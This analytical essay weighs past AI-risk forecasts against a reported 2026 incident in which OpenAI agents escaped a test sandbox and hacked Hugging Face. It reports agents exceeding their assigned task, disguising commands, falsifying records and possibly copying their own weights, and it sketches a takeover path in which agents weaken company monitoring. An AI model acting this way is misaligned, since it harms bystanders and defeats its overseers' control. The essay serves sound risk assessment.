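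In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*, Lawrence Chan, an independent researcher who used to work at METR, credits the researcher Ajeya Cotra with predicting in 2022 that models might seek rewards by exploiting "operational and computer security vulnerabilities." He also quotes the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

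Cotra's main forecast in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) is that AI systems would more likely than not take over the world if three assumptions held: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, training based on human feedback is enough to produce such models, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the discussion clearer, not because she believed them. She thought AI powerful enough to transform the world could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years, and gave it more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten.

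In her story, an AI system called Alex behaves well in the laboratory and turns on people only after its developer has released many copies of it, so the story is not about a break-in during testing. In a footnote, she sets aside the possibility that Alex escapes during training, but calls it plausible and a reason to think the risk is higher than in the story. She gives no probability or date for such an escape.

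Cotra's account of *why* an AI might misbehave fits the July 2026 break-in much better. She argued that training for reward would teach a model to knowingly violate its developers' intentions whenever that raised its score. She said such a model might change records to make results look good, though she expected this to happen after release. METR's investigators found that some OpenAI agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Agents disguised at least one command they ran in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

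But Cotra's story would also have been consistent with no break-in in July. A model that hides its intentions until it can win leaves no evidence, and Cotra allowed that a developer might or might not catch its model trying something too early. The break-in supports her explanation over the view that well-trained models do what people want, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a takeover would follow.

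The passage that Chan quotes from Yudkowsky and Soares is closer to the event. They wrote that an AI able to run code of its own design "could probably find some way to break out of the container running it," and such a breakout did happen. However, the passage describes what an AI could do rather than what it would do, and "probably" could mean 55% or 95%. It also gives no deadline, and Chan notes that Yudkowsky made similar predictions in 2001 and 2017.

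In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits *AI 2027*, which he helped write, with the argument that training agents to complete tasks would give them goals based on success, which they might pursue in ways nobody intended. He calls the break-in a "textbook-perfect" example. That is a fair description of the cause, but the argument didn't include odds that such an agent would break into another company in 2026.

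Some people wanted to extend this credit to untested predictions. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a comment that the people who predicted all this "will continue to be right." They may be, but a correct prediction about why AI agents cheat isn't much evidence about whether banks or governments could stop those agents.

Cotra, by contrast, wrote about her own mistakes. She was one of the three investigators, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got wrong when the investigation began. She had underestimated the number of agents and how much they communicated. She had misunderstood their goal. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to work so hard at falsifying their records. These mistakes were about an event that had already made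 the news, so they don't count against her 2022 essay. But they show that expecting trouble in general had helped her little in guessing the details, even though she was well informed.

### Was there a trigger?

The break-in clearly meets the definition of a trigger, because AI systems caused harm that nobody intended. It is less clear whether it was also unlawful. Chan points out that the same hack would have been illegal if a person had done it, but that the law requires a human defendant who meant to do it.

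The event is easier to identify than its date. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, but OpenAI reports no harm from that. They crashed one of OpenAI's own systems on 4 July. On 9 July an agent took control of part of an outside party's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI didn't mention this incident in its first announcement. The attack on Hugging Face's servers came on 11 July. A question on whether any outside party would be harmed by 10 July might therefore have resolved no at first and yes after the August report.

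Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. In one, according to Chan, an OpenAI model tried to hack METR. A forecaster would count dozens of triggers before July if every such incident qualifies, but possibly none if a trigger requires damage to an outside company's working systems.

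### How far it spread

If Hugging Face was the first victim, the effects spread only a little. The incident also involved four accounts on other services, but agents only read two of them and used the other two to relay traffic or store data. None of the four services suffered a wider break-in.

It makes more sense to treat OpenAI as the first victim, because the agents had already crashed one of its systems. On this reading, the attack on Hugging Face, which came after OpenAI had tried and failed to shut the agents out, counts as propagation. The spread was small, and would fall far short of a threshold such as ten badly affected organisations in three countries.

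It is also unclear how much the defenders did to stop the attack. Hugging Face removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI at first credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity. But METR's investigators found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they didn't know. If those runs had continued, the attack would have been harder to stop. The incident is some evidence that a capable company can contain such an attack, but it shows more clearly that OpenAI couldn't contain its own agents for nearly two weeks.

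The break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed were new triggers. Different models carried them out in separate tests, and none depended on what had happened at Hugging Face. They suggest that triggers of this sort are fairly common when companies test models for hacking skill. Companies may have looked harder for break-ins, or felt more pressure to publish them, after OpenAI's announcement, so the cluster of disclosures doesn't mean that the break-ins happened close together.

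The break-in did not come close to meeting any societal threshold. Nobody died, no population lost access to money or voting, and neither OpenAI's summary nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a dollar figure for the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million, which is also the amount in Manifold's question about a loss-of-control incident in 2026. But he wanted the money to build cyber defences, so even full payment wouldn't have shown that the attack did $100 million of damage.

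### A shutdown, and perhaps a theft

ZA50, the question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, probably resolves yes, about 24 years before its deadline. The experimental model hacked an outside company, and OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access to it. OpenAI hasn't published the model's cost but describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost more than the question's $5 million minimum.

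The model arguably hacked "autonomously" even though OpenAI had set it a hacking task, because the task was to attack software supplied with the test and no person chose Hugging Face as a target. Superforecasters had given ZA50 a 38% chance and AI experts 54%, so a "yes" favours the experts by only about 1.4 to one.

The case also shows a problem with excluding tests from such questions. The models were taking a test, but Hugging Face wasn't part of it. A question that excludes anything a model does "during a test" would leave out the most serious incident of the year. It would be better to exclude only harm that stays inside the test environment.

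The public question on whether an AI will "escape containment" is harder to settle. It requires an AI to end up running on a second server unintentionally. The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers, but the models directing those programs were on OpenAI's computers. A literal reader might say the AI never left, though most newspaper readers would say it had escaped.

A question on whether anyone took the model weights, like the one on Metaculus, needs further evidence. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought the public evidence was consistent with the agents having copied their own weights out of OpenAI. He doubted that they had, because he would have expected the results to be obvious already. METR's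 investigation covered events only up to 13 July, before the agents gained control of the research cluster.

The answer should be no on the published evidence, because nobody has confirmed a theft. However, a stolen file might sit unnoticed on a rented server for months.

### Should people worry more or less?

Cotra had warned in 2022 that both sides might draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible responses to the break-in in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). It came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which was a reason to worry more. He had two reasons to worry less, because a Chinese AI model seemed to have done well in defence and, as far as anyone could tell, nobody had been harmed. Cowen called the net effect "indeterminate" and complained only that few people were considering the reassuring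 parts, though people have treated his post as a claim that the incident was reassuring.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replied that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, hadn't defended anything, because Hugging Face used it to analyse records of the attack afterwards. Hugging Face's account supports him on this, although the company also credits other AI tools with helping to detect the intrusion.

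Alexander responded to Cowen's point about the lack of harm by comparing him to a cancer patient whose first symptom is a mild cough, or a town that feels only light rain at the edge of a hurricane. We can't infer much from a mild first case if the danger grows or has many more chances to cause harm. People also know from ordinary cyberattacks how much damage hacking can do, so they don't need to judge it by a single case.

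One harmless break-in is weak evidence, as Alexander rightly says, but it is still evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 40% of such break-ins do serious harm or that only 2% do, which gives an average of 21%. After one harmless break-in, the milder view has a 62% chance of being right, and the average falls to about 16%. The effect on their overall worry depends on whether they expected a break-in at all.

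| | Chance of a break-in next year | Chance that it does serious harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised person, before | 10% | 21% | 2% |
| Surprised person, after | 60% | 16% | 10% |
| Unsurprised person, before | 60% | 21% | 13% |
| Unsurprised person, after | 60% | 16% | 10% |

The surprised person should worry about five times as much as before, and the unsurprised person slightly less. So Cowen's list and Alexander's impatience are compatible. Alexander called the incident "the world's most predictable thing," so it gives him little reason to worry more. People who had dismissed such break-ins as science fiction should revise their views much more.

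The hurricane comparison also assumes that later cases will be worse, which a sceptic would dispute. Alexander expects them to be worse because AI keeps improving. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the abilities that help models attack also help people build defences. The July break-in can't settle this disagreement, partly because the agents were trying to pass a test. Agents trying to cause damage, or to keep their access secret, might have produced a very different result.

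*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a second post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, is less reassuring. It agrees that people detected, contained and disclosed the attack, but points out that Hugging Face bore costs from an experiment OpenAI chose to run. A developer that doesn't pay for such damage has less reason to prevent it.

### The missing safeguards

The Associated Press also reported the view that nobody should have been very surprised, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* adds that earlier tests had shown GPT-5.6 Sol finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The ability was therefore no surprise, but OpenAI plainly didn't expect the agents to use it against a bystander, since it had built the test environment to keep them away from the internet.

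The safeguards seem to matter a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in these findings, but they are plausible.

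The trigger matters just as much even though safeguards were missing. Companies will probably keep testing models without the full safeguards, and Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for doing so, because testers can't learn how dangerous a model might be if it refuses to hack. Someone who thinks the missing safeguards fully explain the break-in should make two forecasts, one for models with the full safeguards and one for models without them.

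Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned his own side against claiming that the incident proved current alignment techniques (methods of training models to behave as intended) don't work, as many people he knew were doing. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied any such training to some of the models, in which case their behaviour couldn't show that it fails. Alexander called this a useful reminder but noted that it was a guess. OpenAI's August account weakens the point a little, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private data from Hugging Face, and that model had presumably received the usual training. But the experimental model was responsible for most of the attack, and Shlegeris didn't claim that alignment training would have prevented it.

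Cotra made a much bolder claim in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." The figure describes how close the incident seemed to a takeover, not the probability of one, and nobody can check it. She also expected that within six months AI agents would likely be capable of keeping a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company. This forecast has a deadline, but it is about what agents could do, so it could come true without any agent ever gaining such a foothold.

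In her later steps, the agents bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work, while governments come to depend on the company's systems. She calls this path plausible but gives no odds for it. She also doubts there will be another warning this clear, since future agents could hide better. If they do, the absence of visible incidents in 2027 would be only weak evidence against her scenario.

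### The reaction

In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

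All of this is a societal response, not the harm the forecasters had warned about. OpenAI described "significant cost and delays" to its research, but it chose to accept them to reduce a danger. A European fine would be a penalty for the break-in rather than further damage from it.

The response may even have made the final stage less likely. Alexander wrote that the letter had raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. He could think, without contradiction, that the trigger had happened as he expected and that the catastrophe had become less likely.

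The table compares what happened with what forecasters had put on record beforehand.

| | Trigger | Propagation | Societal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in July 2026 | AI agents broke into an outside company | Limited: from OpenAI to Hugging Face and a few accounts elsewhere | None |
| Cotra, 2022 | Escape during training "plausible"; no date or probability | Released copies gain power as human control fades; no separate probability | Takeover more likely than not under three assumptions; no deadline |
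| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | An AI that can run its own code could "probably" break out; no date | Nothing in the passage Chan credits | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence; no date |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Training for success leads agents to pursue unintended goals; no odds of a break-in | AI systems gain influence over companies and governments; a story without odds | In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030; a story without odds |
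| Superforecasters on ZA50 | 38% by 2050, including the shutdown | Not part of the question | Not part of the question |
| AI experts on ZA50 | 54% by 2050, including the shutdown | Not part of the question | Not part of the question |
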